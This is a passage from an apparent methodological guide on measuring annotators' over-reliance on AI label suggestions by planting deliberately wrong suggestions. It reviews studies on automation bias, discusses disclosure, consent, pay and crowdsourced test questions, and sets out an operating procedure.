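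The table shows what different seeding rates are suited to, for a model that is wrong on 8% of items.

| Seeding rate | Experienced error rate | Good for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.5% | Estimating the acceptance rate of a large group with little effect on how people work. Ten probes per person take 2,000 items each. |
| 3% | 10.8% | Permanent monitoring, as at airports. An annotator meets 100 probes in about 3,300 items, enough for a first indication if the errors are hard enough. |
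| 5% | 12.6% | A single test in a project of moderate size, with ten probes in 200 items. Some gold items with correct suggestions can bring the experienced rate down. |
| 10% | 17.2% | Comparing kinds of error or ways of displaying suggestions, when every group works at the same rate. The acceptance rate itself is probably lower than in daily work. |
| 50% | 54% | Piloting the seeded errors and training annotators. It gives no usable estimate of everyday acceptance. |

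## What to tell the annotators

What the acceptance rate measures depends on what annotators know about the suggestions. If nobody has warned them, it measures how they behave in ordinary work, but if they know that some suggestions are wrong on purpose, it measures how well they find errors when they are looking for them. A company that tests forewarned annotators and treats the result as their everyday performance will overestimate the accuracy of its labels.

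The table's rows are ordered from least to most disclosure, except for the last one, explaining the test afterward, which is usually combined with telling annotators nothing beforehand.

| What annotators learn | Example | What the acceptance rate then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about reliability | "The form shows a suggested label." | What people do unwarned, given whatever they already believe about such tools |
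| The assistant can be wrong | "Suggestions may be incorrect." | Much the same, for a project whose tool carries this notice |
| A stated accuracy | "The program is right on 92% of items." | What people do with that figure in mind |
| Some errors are deliberate | "We sometimes show suggestions that we know are wrong." | What people do when any item might be a test |
| The seeding rate | "About one suggestion in 20 is wrong on purpose." | How well people find errors when they know how many to expect |
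| Feedback after each probe | "That suggestion was wrong on purpose. The right label is 'Unrelated'." | How well people do while somebody is training them |
| An explanation at the end | Nothing until the test is over | Unwarned behaviour, but only the first time |

### The source of the suggestion and the record of it

Even an organiser who says nothing about reliability usually tells annotators where the suggestions come from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, studied the effect of naming the source with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Each was told, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. The suggestion was too harsh in one version of the exercise, which had four right answers and deserved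 an 8, and too generous in the other, which had one right answer and deserved a 2.

The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each mark was from the deserved one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, mark credited to a colleague | Average distance, mark credited to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
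| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it came from an AI. The difference is 0.2 points (14%) in the table and 0.3 points (the 22% that the researchers report) after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. For the generous mark, the source made no significant difference. The headline of Monash University's press release on the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad.

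Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers kept the AI's harsh mark because they thought the AI was competent. This is doubtful, since teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after marking. The experiment also had no group that marked without a suggestion. Teachers were further off with the generous mark, whether it came from the AI or the colleague, and they may dislike giving a 2. The same researchers registered a separate trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), that includes teachers who see no AI grade.

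In a seeded-error test, the organisers should tell annotators that the wrong suggestions come from the same source as the ordinary ones. When the suggestions are scores, the organisers should also plant some that are too high and some that are too low, and report the results for each separately, because an average could hide an effect that occurs in only one direction.

Annotators may also care whether anyone can later see that they disagreed with the machine. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw results from a fictitious AI, whose answers one of the researchers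 had chosen. It was wrong on 12 X-rays, calling 4 cancers normal and 8 healthy patients abnormal. The researchers said before one session that they would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and before another that they would delete them. In the last session they again said they would keep the results, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI reported something abnormal.

The table shows the radiologists' errors on those 12 X-rays. The researchers analysed five of the six readers.

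| | Cancers not followed up | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Subtracting the first row gives the excess acceptance. For the cancers it was 30 points when the result stayed on file and 24 when it didn't, and for the healthy patients it was 35 and 29. So most of the excess came from the wrong advice itself, and keeping the result on file added a little. Only the 5.5-point difference for healthy patients was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Five radiologists reading 8 X-rays make 40 readings, so that difference is about two readings. The box session always came last, so practice may explain part of its lower miss rate.

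Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists see agreement as the safer choice when the AI's opinion is recorded. Annotators could feel the same if a client can compare their answers with the suggestions. Annotation software generally stores both, so the simplest course is to tell annotators truthfully whether the client can compare them, using the same wording during the test as in the rest of the project.

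### General warnings

Many tools carry a notice that their output may be wrong. Experimenters use similar wording to avoid raising or lowering trust. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), for example, called the output of a simulated AI "suggestions" to make clear that it could be incorrect, and gave no accuracy figure or feedback.

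A notice of this kind probably changes little. In a small survey of 52 people, Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant difference in how much people said a disclaimer had influenced them, whether it was bold, in a banner or missing altogether. (People rating the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there gave it 3.1 out of 5, so the ratings may not mean much.)

Better evidence comes from doctors who had far more than a notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan where all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for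 three of the cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the 44 doctors consulted the recommendations, and the group given flawed ones scored significantly lower. Since all the doctors had the training, we can't tell from the trial how much it helped, only that it didn't remove the effect.

Information about reliability can also lower trust in a machine that people should trust more. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares people who had support in calibrating their trust with people who didn't. When the AI was overconfident, average trust in its accuracy was 4.4 with the support and 5.2 without. When the AI was underconfident, trust was also lower with the support, at 4.4 against 5.0. Trust hardly differed when the AI's confidence was accurate. An organiser who adds a warning should therefore check whether annotators start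 changing more of the correct suggestions.

### A stated accuracy

Stating the model's accuracy as a number has a clearer effect. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at 40 speed dates would want to see their date again. For each date, a worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some workers had no information about the model's accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Halfway through, each worker saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

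In the first half, workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing, although all of them saw the same predictions. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer. After workers saw the model's real accuracy on the feedback screen, the stated accuracy explained 1.4%, so its effect was weaker but hadn't disappeared. In a second experiment, with 757 workers, the model was right on only 55% of the first 20 dates. After learning this, workers who had been told 90% followed it about as often as those who had been told 60%. In a third, with 1,042 workers, the stated accuracy was either 50% or 90%, and it still had an effect after the same poor performance.

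Annotators rarely get a feedback screen. They can judge the model's real accuracy only from the errors they notice, so a stated accuracy figure could influence them for much longer than it did these workers.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested what happens when the AI is often wrong. Their 545 participants read five transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and about half of the participants knew how many.

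| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, accuracy not stated | Switched to the AI, accuracy stated | Final accuracy, not stated | Final accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People who didn't know the accuracy relied on all three AIs about equally. On average, they expected the AI to be right on three out of five transcripts. This explains the pattern quite well, because telling people the accuracy was 60% gave them no new information, while telling them a lower figure made them more cautious.

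The benefit for their answers is less certain. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that an AI that was right 20% of the time lowered people's accuracy by 5 points when they didn't know how bad it was, and that disclosure prevented the loss. But the uninformed group fell from about 31% to 26%, while the informed group started and finished at about 25%. The difference in starting accuracy, before anybody had seen the AI, was probably chance. Even the informed participants also used this AI more than they should have. Given its accuracy, each of the other two contestants was the real one 40% of the time on average, so switching to its guess almost never made sense, yet they did so on 14% of the transcripts.

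In both experiments, people who weren't given an accuracy figure behaved roughly as if the model were right 60% or 70% of the time. Most annotation models are much more accurate than that. If annotators think the same way, telling them that the model is right on 92% of items will probably lead them to accept more suggestions, including wrong ones. The finished labels could still improve, but an acceptance rate measured without a stated accuracy won't apply to a project where the software tells annotators how accurate the model is.

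The accuracy figure given to annotators also has to be true during the test. With the invented company's 5,000 seeded errors, only 87.6% of the suggestions annotators see are right, so "92% of these suggestions are right" is false. The company can keep the statement true by giving most of the gold items correct suggestions, so that the error rate stays at 8%. Yin and colleagues avoided lying in a similar way, by building four models that were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accurate on a separate set of 500 people but made identical predictions for the 40 speed dates.

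Organisers who want to know how accurate annotators think the model is should ask them at the end. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked before showing the AI's guesses, the question changed how often people switched to the worst AI.

### Announcing the planted errors

Annotators who know that some suggestions are wrong on purpose have a new reason to check them. They may also become too suspicious of correct suggestions, much as Chen and Howe's participants raised more false alarms when they knew about the extra targets. The results of an announced test should therefore always include the overcorrection rate.

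However, an announcement doesn't always make people more alert. The Boston radiologists had agreed to the hidden test cases, but they still missed more of the cancers in the clinic than when they later read only test cases. If a contract mentions planted errors in one sentence and annotators then see a few a week, they may soon work much as they did before.

An organiser can measure the effect of the announcement by making it to a random half of the annotators. Suppose annotators accept 35% of the wrong suggestions without the announcement and 20% with it, while the unaided group gives the same wrong answers 12% of the time. The announcement then removes 15 of the 23 points of excess acceptance, and those 15 are probably due to time pressure or habit. The other 8 remain even when people expect errors, so the annotators probably need clearer instructions or better information on the screen.

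Telling annotators the exact seeding rate could lead them to stop checking early. If every block of 20 items contains one planted error and the stated rate is one in 20, annotators could work out the pattern. Someone who finds the planted error at the fourth item might then accept the next 16 suggestions unchecked, although a model that is wrong on 8% of items makes an average of 1.3 errors of its own among them. An upper limit, such as "never more than one in 20", is honest and doesn't tell annotators how many planted errors to expect.

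### Whether feedback teaches people to catch errors

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a machine when they can see that it is wrong. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

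| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 70% recover with the drug, 20% without | | | |
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average rating of the drug | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: 70% recover with or without the drug | | | |
| Patients who got the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average rating of the drug | 68 | 47 | 0 |

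The physicians still believed the classification after seeing 60 outcomes that gave it no support. In Experiment 1 they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5. In Experiment 2 they also thought a useless drug worked.

Part of the explanation may be the evidence they collected. In Experiment 2 the average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered. To discover that the drug did nothing, the physician had to compare them with the patients who didn't get it. Following the AI had left only 7 of those, about 5 of whom also recovered.

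Feedback may still work. Every group in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues saw outcomes on the screen, so the outcomes may have helped a little. That feedback was also indirect, since a single recovery never proves a classification wrong. Annotators who get a message after a probe learn directly that the suggestion was wrong and what the right label is. The accuracy screen that Yin and colleagues used was almost as direct, and people did change how far they followed the model after reading it. The experiment by Vinas and colleagues is closer to the situation of annotators who get no feedback and could notice only from the items themselves that a model has become unreliable, and it gives little reason to expect that they will.

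Feedback after each probe turns the test into training, because every message changes how the annotator treats the next item. It also shows annotators which items are tests, and they may tell their colleagues. If the organisers want both to measure anchoring and to train annotators, they can measure first without feedback, then give feedback to a random half of the annotators for a few weeks, and then measure everyone again with new wrong suggestions. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of feedback from that of practice.

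The messages should cover some correct suggestions too. An annotator who labels 200 items, ten of them probes, will see about 175 correct suggestions. If the only messages are about the ten probes, the model will look worse than it is, and the annotator may start to change good labels.

### Consent and deception

A hidden test is the most direct way to find out what people do when they aren't expecting one. The harm to the annotator is usually small, since a wrong suggestion takes a few seconds to handle and the organisers remove the resulting label from the data. Most annotators also expect some quality control. If nobody tests them, wrong labels may end up in medical or legal data, where they could hurt people who never agreed to that risk.

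When organisers seed errors, they deliberately mislead annotators through a tool they provided and perhaps encouraged them to use, which an ordinary test question doesn't do. An annotator who finds out later may stop trusting the suggestions, including the good ones, and may doubt whatever else the organisers say. The extra checking also reduces the earnings of annotators paid per item. And annotators who depend on the project for their income can't easily refuse, so ticking a consent box may not show that they agreed freely.

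Part of this disagreement goes away once one distinguishes withholding information from saying something false. If annotators agree beforehand that some suggestions will be wrong on purpose, the organisers can withhold the timing without lying. The Boston clinic worked this way, and so in effect do airports that project false threats. This is the best arrangement for most annotation projects. The announcement will probably lower the acceptance rate somewhat at first, but if the test runs permanently, annotators also do their everyday work knowing that some suggestions are deliberately wrong.

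Bernstein and colleagues went further and falsely told their radiologists that the study would compare several AI programs, that the researchers would keep or delete the AI's results, and that two of the researchers would rank each reader against the others. They did give the AI's true accuracy. An ethics board had approved the procedures, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. One of the six radiologists still guessed that the researchers might be studying his or her behaviour, so they excluded that reader from the analysis. Sceptical readers may be the ones who best resist wrong advice, so excluding them could make the group look more anchored than it is. A report should give the results with and without them.

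The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the value of the study justifies it and no workable alternative exists. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. US federal rules exempt some brief, harmless behavioural experiments from most requirements even if they mislead people, as long as the participants agreed in advance to be misled. A company that checks its own annotators may fall outside these rules, but its annotators have the same interests as research participants and often more to lose. The Greek teachers spent seven minutes on a survey about an imaginary exercise, whereas an annotator may work on a project for months.

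### Pay and rejection

Bonuses have done little for accuracy in these experiments, which is a reason not to tie pay to the probes, even though the probes seem to show who is careful. In the study by Yin and colleagues, a bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction, worth up to $4 on top of $1.50, made no significant difference to how often workers followed the model. The bonus in the emissions experiment made no significant difference either, and the one in the film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues helped only a little.

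Penalties would also fall on annotators who aren't anchored. Suppose a platform rejects the work of anyone who accepts even one of ten seeded errors. An annotator who isn't influenced by the suggestions, but gives the same wrong answers 12% of the time because the items are hard, has a 72% chance of failing (1 − 0.88¹⁰). With so few probes, a more lenient rule would still penalize some annotators for bad luck. If annotators lose money for accepting a wrong suggestion but not for changing a right one, they do best by rejecting every suggestion they are unsure of.

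Organisers should pay for seeded items at the normal rate. At 20 seconds each, the invented company's 5,000 seeded items add up to about 28 hours of work. Organisers should use the results to assess groups of annotators or to offer extra training. If they want individual scores to affect pay or future work, they need many more seeded items and a score for overcorrection, and they have to tell annotators before the work begins. Annotators also need a way to dispute gold labels, since some of the labels will be wrong.

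### Wording for consent and debriefing

For a project that announces the test, the consent text could read:

> A computer program suggests a label for each item, and you decide on the final label. The program makes mistakes. We also show some suggestions that we know are wrong, never more than one in 20, to find out how often people notice. We won't tell you which ones they are until the test is over. We pay for these items like any others, and your answers to them will not affect your pay or your place on the project. We publish results only for the whole group. You can ask us to leave out your results and still keep working.

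If the organisers need unwarned annotators, they can ask for consent to the secrecy itself:

> This study is about how people label items with the help of a computer program. We can't explain its full purpose now because that might change how you work. Some of what we tell you may be incomplete or misleading. We will explain everything at the end, and you can then withdraw your answers and still keep your full payment.

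Before the debriefing, the organisers should ask each annotator an open question, such as "Did anything about the suggestions seem unusual?" This identifies those who had guessed that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, without revealing it to the others. The organisers should then explain the test to everyone at about the same time, so that those who finish first don't tell the rest.

The debriefing also has to repair what the test may have damaged. Someone who accepted a wrong painkiller dose may go home believing it, so the organisers should list the right answers. They should report the planted errors separately from the program's own, so that annotators can judge how far to trust the suggestions from then on:

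> Ten of the 200 suggestions you saw were wrong on purpose. The list below shows them with the right answers. We chose errors that look convincing, and most people miss some of them. The other suggestions came from the program, which gets about 8 in 100 wrong. We didn't tell you beforehand because people check more closely when they expect a test. We have removed the planted errors from the finished data, and your pay stays the same. If you don't want us to use your answers, or you think one of ours is wrong, please write to us within two weeks.

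After annotators are told about the test, later rounds with the same people will measure what they do when they know that planted errors are possible. A comparison with the first result therefore also needs some annotators who are new to the project.

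## Running probes inside a crowdsourced labeling project

Crowdsourcing platforms check their workers with test questions, which are ordinary items whose right answers the organisers already know. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings on CrowdFlower, a popular platform at the time. A new worker started with a quiz of ten test questions. After that, one item on every page of ten was a test question, and workers had to get at least 70% of them right.

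A test question checks whether a worker understands the task and is paying attention, while a probe checks whether they resist a wrong suggestion, so the same person can pass one and fail the other. Given an empty form, an annotator might read the tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit and correctly choose "Unrelated". If "Comment" is already filled in, she might glance at the tweet and move on. Another worker might distrust the machine but misunderstand the categories. He would pass the probe by changing "Comment" to "Refuting", but fail the test question by choosing "Refuting" on an empty form.

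A project needs both test questions and wrong-suggestion probes, and it can get them from the same gold items. If a random half of the annotators see a gold item with an empty form and the other half see it with a wrong suggestion, the empty forms work as test questions and also give the unaided rate *U*.

### Writing test questions and choosing their answers

Projects prefer a small set of test questions because experts have to write the answers and workers are paid for items that add nothing to the data. But workers will recognise a question if they see it too often. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues reduced the cost of test questions by using a program to generate them, injecting known errors into data that workers had already labelled. For example, if several workers have confirmed a shop's address, a program can change the house number and ask the next worker whether the address is right.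 When the job is to check a displayed value, as in the emissions experiment, an item like this is already a seeded error. An anchoring test also compares these workers with people who have to find the value themselves.

The mix of right answers also affects how people work. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, asked workers whether products matched what a shopper had searched for. An iPhone case, for instance, doesn't match a search for "iPhone". In the items that counted, 83% of the right answers were "Not Matching". Each worker first had to pass a training round of 20 items, then got five more training questions for every 20 ordinary ones, with an explanation after each mistake. The researchers divided workers into five groups and gave each group training questions with a different mix of right answers.

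Workers picked up the mix of answers in the training questions and applied it to the rest of the job. When 8% of the training answers were "Not Matching", the average worker got 69% of the ordinary items right. Accuracy rose as the training mix got closer to the real one, reaching 79% when 84% of the training answers were "Not Matching". That is still below the 83% a worker would have scored by always choosing "Not Matching". Majority votes were most accurate (88%) in the group whose training answers were about half "Not Matching", compared with 85% in the group with the realistic mix. Le and colleagues therefore recommend an even mix. But the three-point difference is weak evidence for this, because only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each group and the share of another answer, "Off Topic", changed along with "Not Matching".

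In a seeded-error test, both the wrong suggestions and the correct labels need to vary. If every planted error puts "Comment" on an unrelated tweet, an annotator may learn to doubt "Comment" and catch the probes without reading the tweets. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the gold items roughly the same mix of labels as the ordinary ones, and to choose wrong suggestions in roughly the same proportions as the model's own mistakes.

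### Damaged translations

Researchers who compare translation programs have used a cruder test for years. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) pays people to judge the output of competing systems. In a method called Error Span Annotation, raters mark the wrong parts of a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. To check that raters are reading, the organisers damage some translations, for example by changing "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Each rater sees both versions at different points in the work and should score the damaged one lower.

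In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters gave the damaged sentence a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the damaged words in only 56%. A rater can evidently notice that a sentence is bad and lower the score without marking the problem. A project that judged its raters by scores alone would think them careful, even though they left almost half of the planted errors unmarked.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used damaged translations as something close to probes. A program based on the language model GPT-4 first marked suspected errors, and professional translators then corrected the marks and scored the translations. Twelve of every 100 passages were checks in which the program's marks left out the damaged words, so a translator who relied on the marks would miss the damage.

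| Result on the damaged translations | Raters without AI marks | Raters with AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% |
| Marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Marked the damaged words | 56% | 71% |

If missing the damage counts as accepting the wrong suggestion, raters with AI marks accepted it 29% of the time, while unaided raters missed the same kind of damage 44% of the time. The excess acceptance is −15 points, so the marks appear to have helped. But raters with AI marks were less likely to score the damaged version lower, perhaps because they based the score partly on the marks already there. Zouhar and colleagues average the three rows and get 69% with AI marks and 65% without, which hides that the difference between the groups isn't in the same direction in every row.

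The unaided figures are also identical to those in *Error Span Annotation*, so they seem to come from that earlier work. If so, raters weren't randomly assigned to the two conditions, and the translators who worked with AI marks may simply have been better at spotting damage.

Damaged items now have a larger role because more raters start from existing marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes an experiment in which professional translators revised error marks made by human raters and by two automatic systems. WMT used Error Span Annotation for 14 language pairs in 2025, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). When raters start from existing marks, an unmarked damaged passage tests whether they still read the rest of the sentence.

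The test is still very easy because "Squirrels are never" is so implausible as a translation, and raters who catch it may miss a subtle mistranslation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's raters with better-qualified ones who used the same marking method. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on a passage and marked 0.65 errors, while the better-qualified raters spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Some of the additional marks may be wrong or trivial, but a fivefold difference suggests that raters who could easily pass an attention check still miss many errors.

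### Deciding whom to test next

If every annotator gets one probe per page, most probes go to people whose earlier answers have already shown how strongly they are anchored. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a way to avoid unnecessary samples when inspecting a batch of goods. The inspector decides after each result whether to stop or take another sample, and so can judge the batch from fewer samples.

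Suppose the organisers want to tell careful annotators, who accept 15% of seeded errors, from careless ones, who accept 50%. They start with even odds that an annotator is careless. Each accepted error multiplies those odds by 0.50 ÷ 0.15, or 3.3, and each rejected error multiplies them by 0.50 ÷ 0.85, or 0.59. They stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which takes at least three acceptances or six rejections. On average, this rule needs roughly ten probes for a careful annotator and eight for a careless one, while a fixed-length test with the same misclassification rates needs about 16.

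This works with so few probes only because 15% and 50% are far apart. An annotator who accepts 35% could end up on either side, so the result should lead to a closer look, not a dismissal. The rule also interferes with measuring anchoring. Annotators with unclear results see more wrong suggestions than their colleagues, which may change how they work. And since the number of probes depends on earlier answers, pooling all the probes distorts the group's acceptance rate. The organisers should calculate that rate only from a fixed set of probes that everybody gets.

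### The operating procedure

Once the organisers have written and screened the errors, they mainly need to keep the gold items separate in the backend while making them look ordinary to annotators.

1. Reserve the gold items before anyone trains the model. If the model has learned from them, as it had in the tweet study, its own suggestions on those items will be unusually good.
2. Mix the gold items with ordinary ones from the same sources and dates. The item numbers should follow the same pattern, and the suggestions should have the same format and appear at the same speed. A wrong suggestion that the software reads from a file might otherwise show up a second before the ones that the model has to compute.
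3. Log every display. The record needs the annotator, the item, the time, the position in the session, the exact suggestion on the screen, whether the model or the organisers supplied it, and the final answer.
4. Put the numbers of all gold items on an exclusion list, and apply it every time anyone exports the data. This matters even more when the model keeps learning from finished labels, because the accepted errors would otherwise teach it to make the planted mistakes itself.
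5. Retire a gold item once it has appeared as often as an ordinary item does. If three people label each ordinary item, a gold item that turns up twenty times will stand out. Items that annotators have received feedback on should go immediately.
6. Write down what will happen at each result before the test begins. One rule might be that if the excess acceptance for any kind of error is above 20 points, the project stops showing suggestions for that label until it has improved the instructions. Another might be that if an annotator accepts more than 10 of 20 seeded errors, a colleague reviews 50 of their ordinary labels before anyone takes a decision. Otherwise, the organisers may choose the threshold after they have seen who would fall below it.

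### Gold items or new ones

The invented company could skip the 5,000 gold items and plant its wrong suggestions on 5,000 of the 100,000 new items instead. This seems to add no labeling cost, because annotators would have to label those items anyway.

| | Errors on 5,000 gold items | Errors on 5,000 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Extra judgements during the test | 5,000 | 0 |
| Wrong labels that the seeded errors put into the data, at 35% acceptance | 0 | 1,750 |
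| Extra judgements to repair the data | 0 | 1,750 if the log is complete |
| Damage if the log disappears | The company loses the result of the test | The company loses the result, and the 1,750 wrong labels stay in the data |

Without a test, and with the same 35% acceptance rate, annotators would leave 2,800 of the model's 8,000 errors in place. Planting errors on 5,000 of the new items replaces the model's suggestions there, so annotators would leave 2,660 of the model's errors and 1,750 planted ones, or 4,410 in total. The test would increase the number of errors in the company's data by more than half unless someone traces the planted errors and relabels those items.

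The company also can't be sure that the planted suggestions are wrong, because on new items it has only the model's label to go by. It can replace that label with a different one, but the model's label was already wrong on about 400 of the 5,000 items. If there are four possible labels and the company picks the replacement at random from the other three, the replacement will be right on about a third of those 400 items, or roughly 130. The test counts annotators who accept those suggestions as anchored, even though they gave the right label.

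When the answers are categories, relabelling only the 1,750 items where annotators accepted the planted label is enough, because the other annotators at least rejected it. When the answers are scores, an annotator may reject a wrong 8 but still give a score pulled towards it, which makes the data worse. The company should then redo all 5,000 items with people who haven't seen the planted scores, so the new items need as many judgements as the gold items would have.

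### How a test fails, and how the failure shows

Workers who compare notes may learn which items are tests, because a small gold set has to be reused many times. Checco and colleagues simulated this with logs from two past jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The simulated workers answered carefully only where they suspected a test. Their average accuracy stayed above the required 70% even though they did this for just half of the questions in the larger job, and as few as a fifth in some versions of the smaller one. The simulation assumed that all the workers cooperated, which would be rare in practice.

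Leaked test questions do more damage when they carry deliberately wrong suggestions. An annotator who recognises an ordinary test question knows to be careful but still has to find the answer. If every test question carries a wrong suggestion, an annotator who recognises one also knows that the suggestion is wrong. Giving the same question a right suggestion for some annotators and a wrong one for others removes this clue, though it doesn't help if annotators share the answers themselves.

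To detect a leak, the organisers can add new seeded errors every week and compare how often annotators accept them with how often they accept the reused ones. If annotators accept 35% of the seeded errors on new items but only 15% on equally hard items that have been used for a month, they have probably learned to recognise the old items. Enlarging the gold set helps, but in one of the examples by Checco and colleagues, raising its share from 4.4% to 12.4% of the questions would have added 54% to the cost of the job. Keeping annotators for longer is cheaper. Fewer people then take the entrance quiz, so each test question comes up less often, and experienced annotators may also do better work.

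Losing the log of suggestions is probably a more common failure. Some annotation software might overwrite a suggestion when an annotator changes it, so the finished file shows "Unrelated" but not the original "Comment". If different annotators saw different suggestions on the same gold item, nobody can reconstruct the acceptance rate from the answers alone. A trial run with twenty made-up items will reveal this problem in an afternoon. During the test, comparing the number of logged probes with the planned number each day will reveal any later losses.

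Planting only one kind of error can leave a project unable to tell whether annotators accept the mistakes its model usually makes. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the researchers wanted the program to miss as few errors as possible, so it tended to mark words that were fine. Yet every check tested whether raters would catch an error the program had left unmarked. The program proposed an average of 1.51 errors per passage, and the raters who corrected its work ended up with 1.63, while unaided raters marked only 0.45. The program may have found many real errors that unaided raters miss, or the raters may have left many false marks in place. The checks can't distinguish between these explanations, but planting false marks on good translations could. Organisers of any project can look for this problem by comparing the kinds of error in the seeded set with those in a small sample of the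 model's output that an expert has corrected.

Blatant errors can also affect the work that follows them. The raters accepted 84% of the program's marks in the document just before a damaged translation and 73% in the document just after it. With 12 checks in every 100 passages, much of the work came shortly after a check. Zouhar and colleagues found that raters edited about as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, and concluded that the raters had not come to rely more on the program. But the checks may have kept the raters alert, and raters working without checks might well become less careful.

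Rejecting people on ten or so probes removes many who are no worse than their colleagues, because luck affects such a short test too much. The sign of this problem is a high dismissal rate among people whose answers to test questions and ordinary labels look fine. Adding a rule against working too fast can make it worse, because it also catches honest people who work quickly.

### Errors that outlast the suggestions

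Removing the probe answers from the data doesn't help if the annotators have learned something wrong from the probes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied what people do after a faulty machine has gone. Participants had the easy task of deciding whether patients had an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of fictitious tissue samples. A fictitious AI advised some of the participants and was right on 50 of the 60 samples. The ten it got wrong all had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

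In their second experiment, the researchers then switched the AI off and showed everyone another 25 samples. Participants who had worked with the AI still got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never had advice. While the first group had the AI, the figures were 35% and 6%. In a third experiment, the error rate barely fell when the AI was switched off, from 37% to 33%. Working alone first didn't protect people, as their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI started to advise them.

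Some people who worked with the AI in Vicente and Matute's experiment probably learned its mistake as a rule. The experiment included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. People who had worked with the AI put 2.9 out of 5 of these in the category that the AI had wrongly given the 40/60 samples, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't. Vicente and Matute mention that people may need some time to start looking properly again after relying on a machine, but a lapse in attention wouldn't push their answers in that particular direction.

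Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the experiment but added a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. This time the AI was always wrong on samples with 60% dark cells. The table gives the error rates on those samples in the experiment that included people who never received advice.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, AI off for everyone |
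|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI advice, warning | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never had advice, while the warned group didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning reduced the carry-over. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the warning worked. An earlier experiment in the same paper is better evidence that it did, since warned participants made fewer errors overall.

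*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in a range of tasks. People who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves, including when the AI was a widely used image generator.

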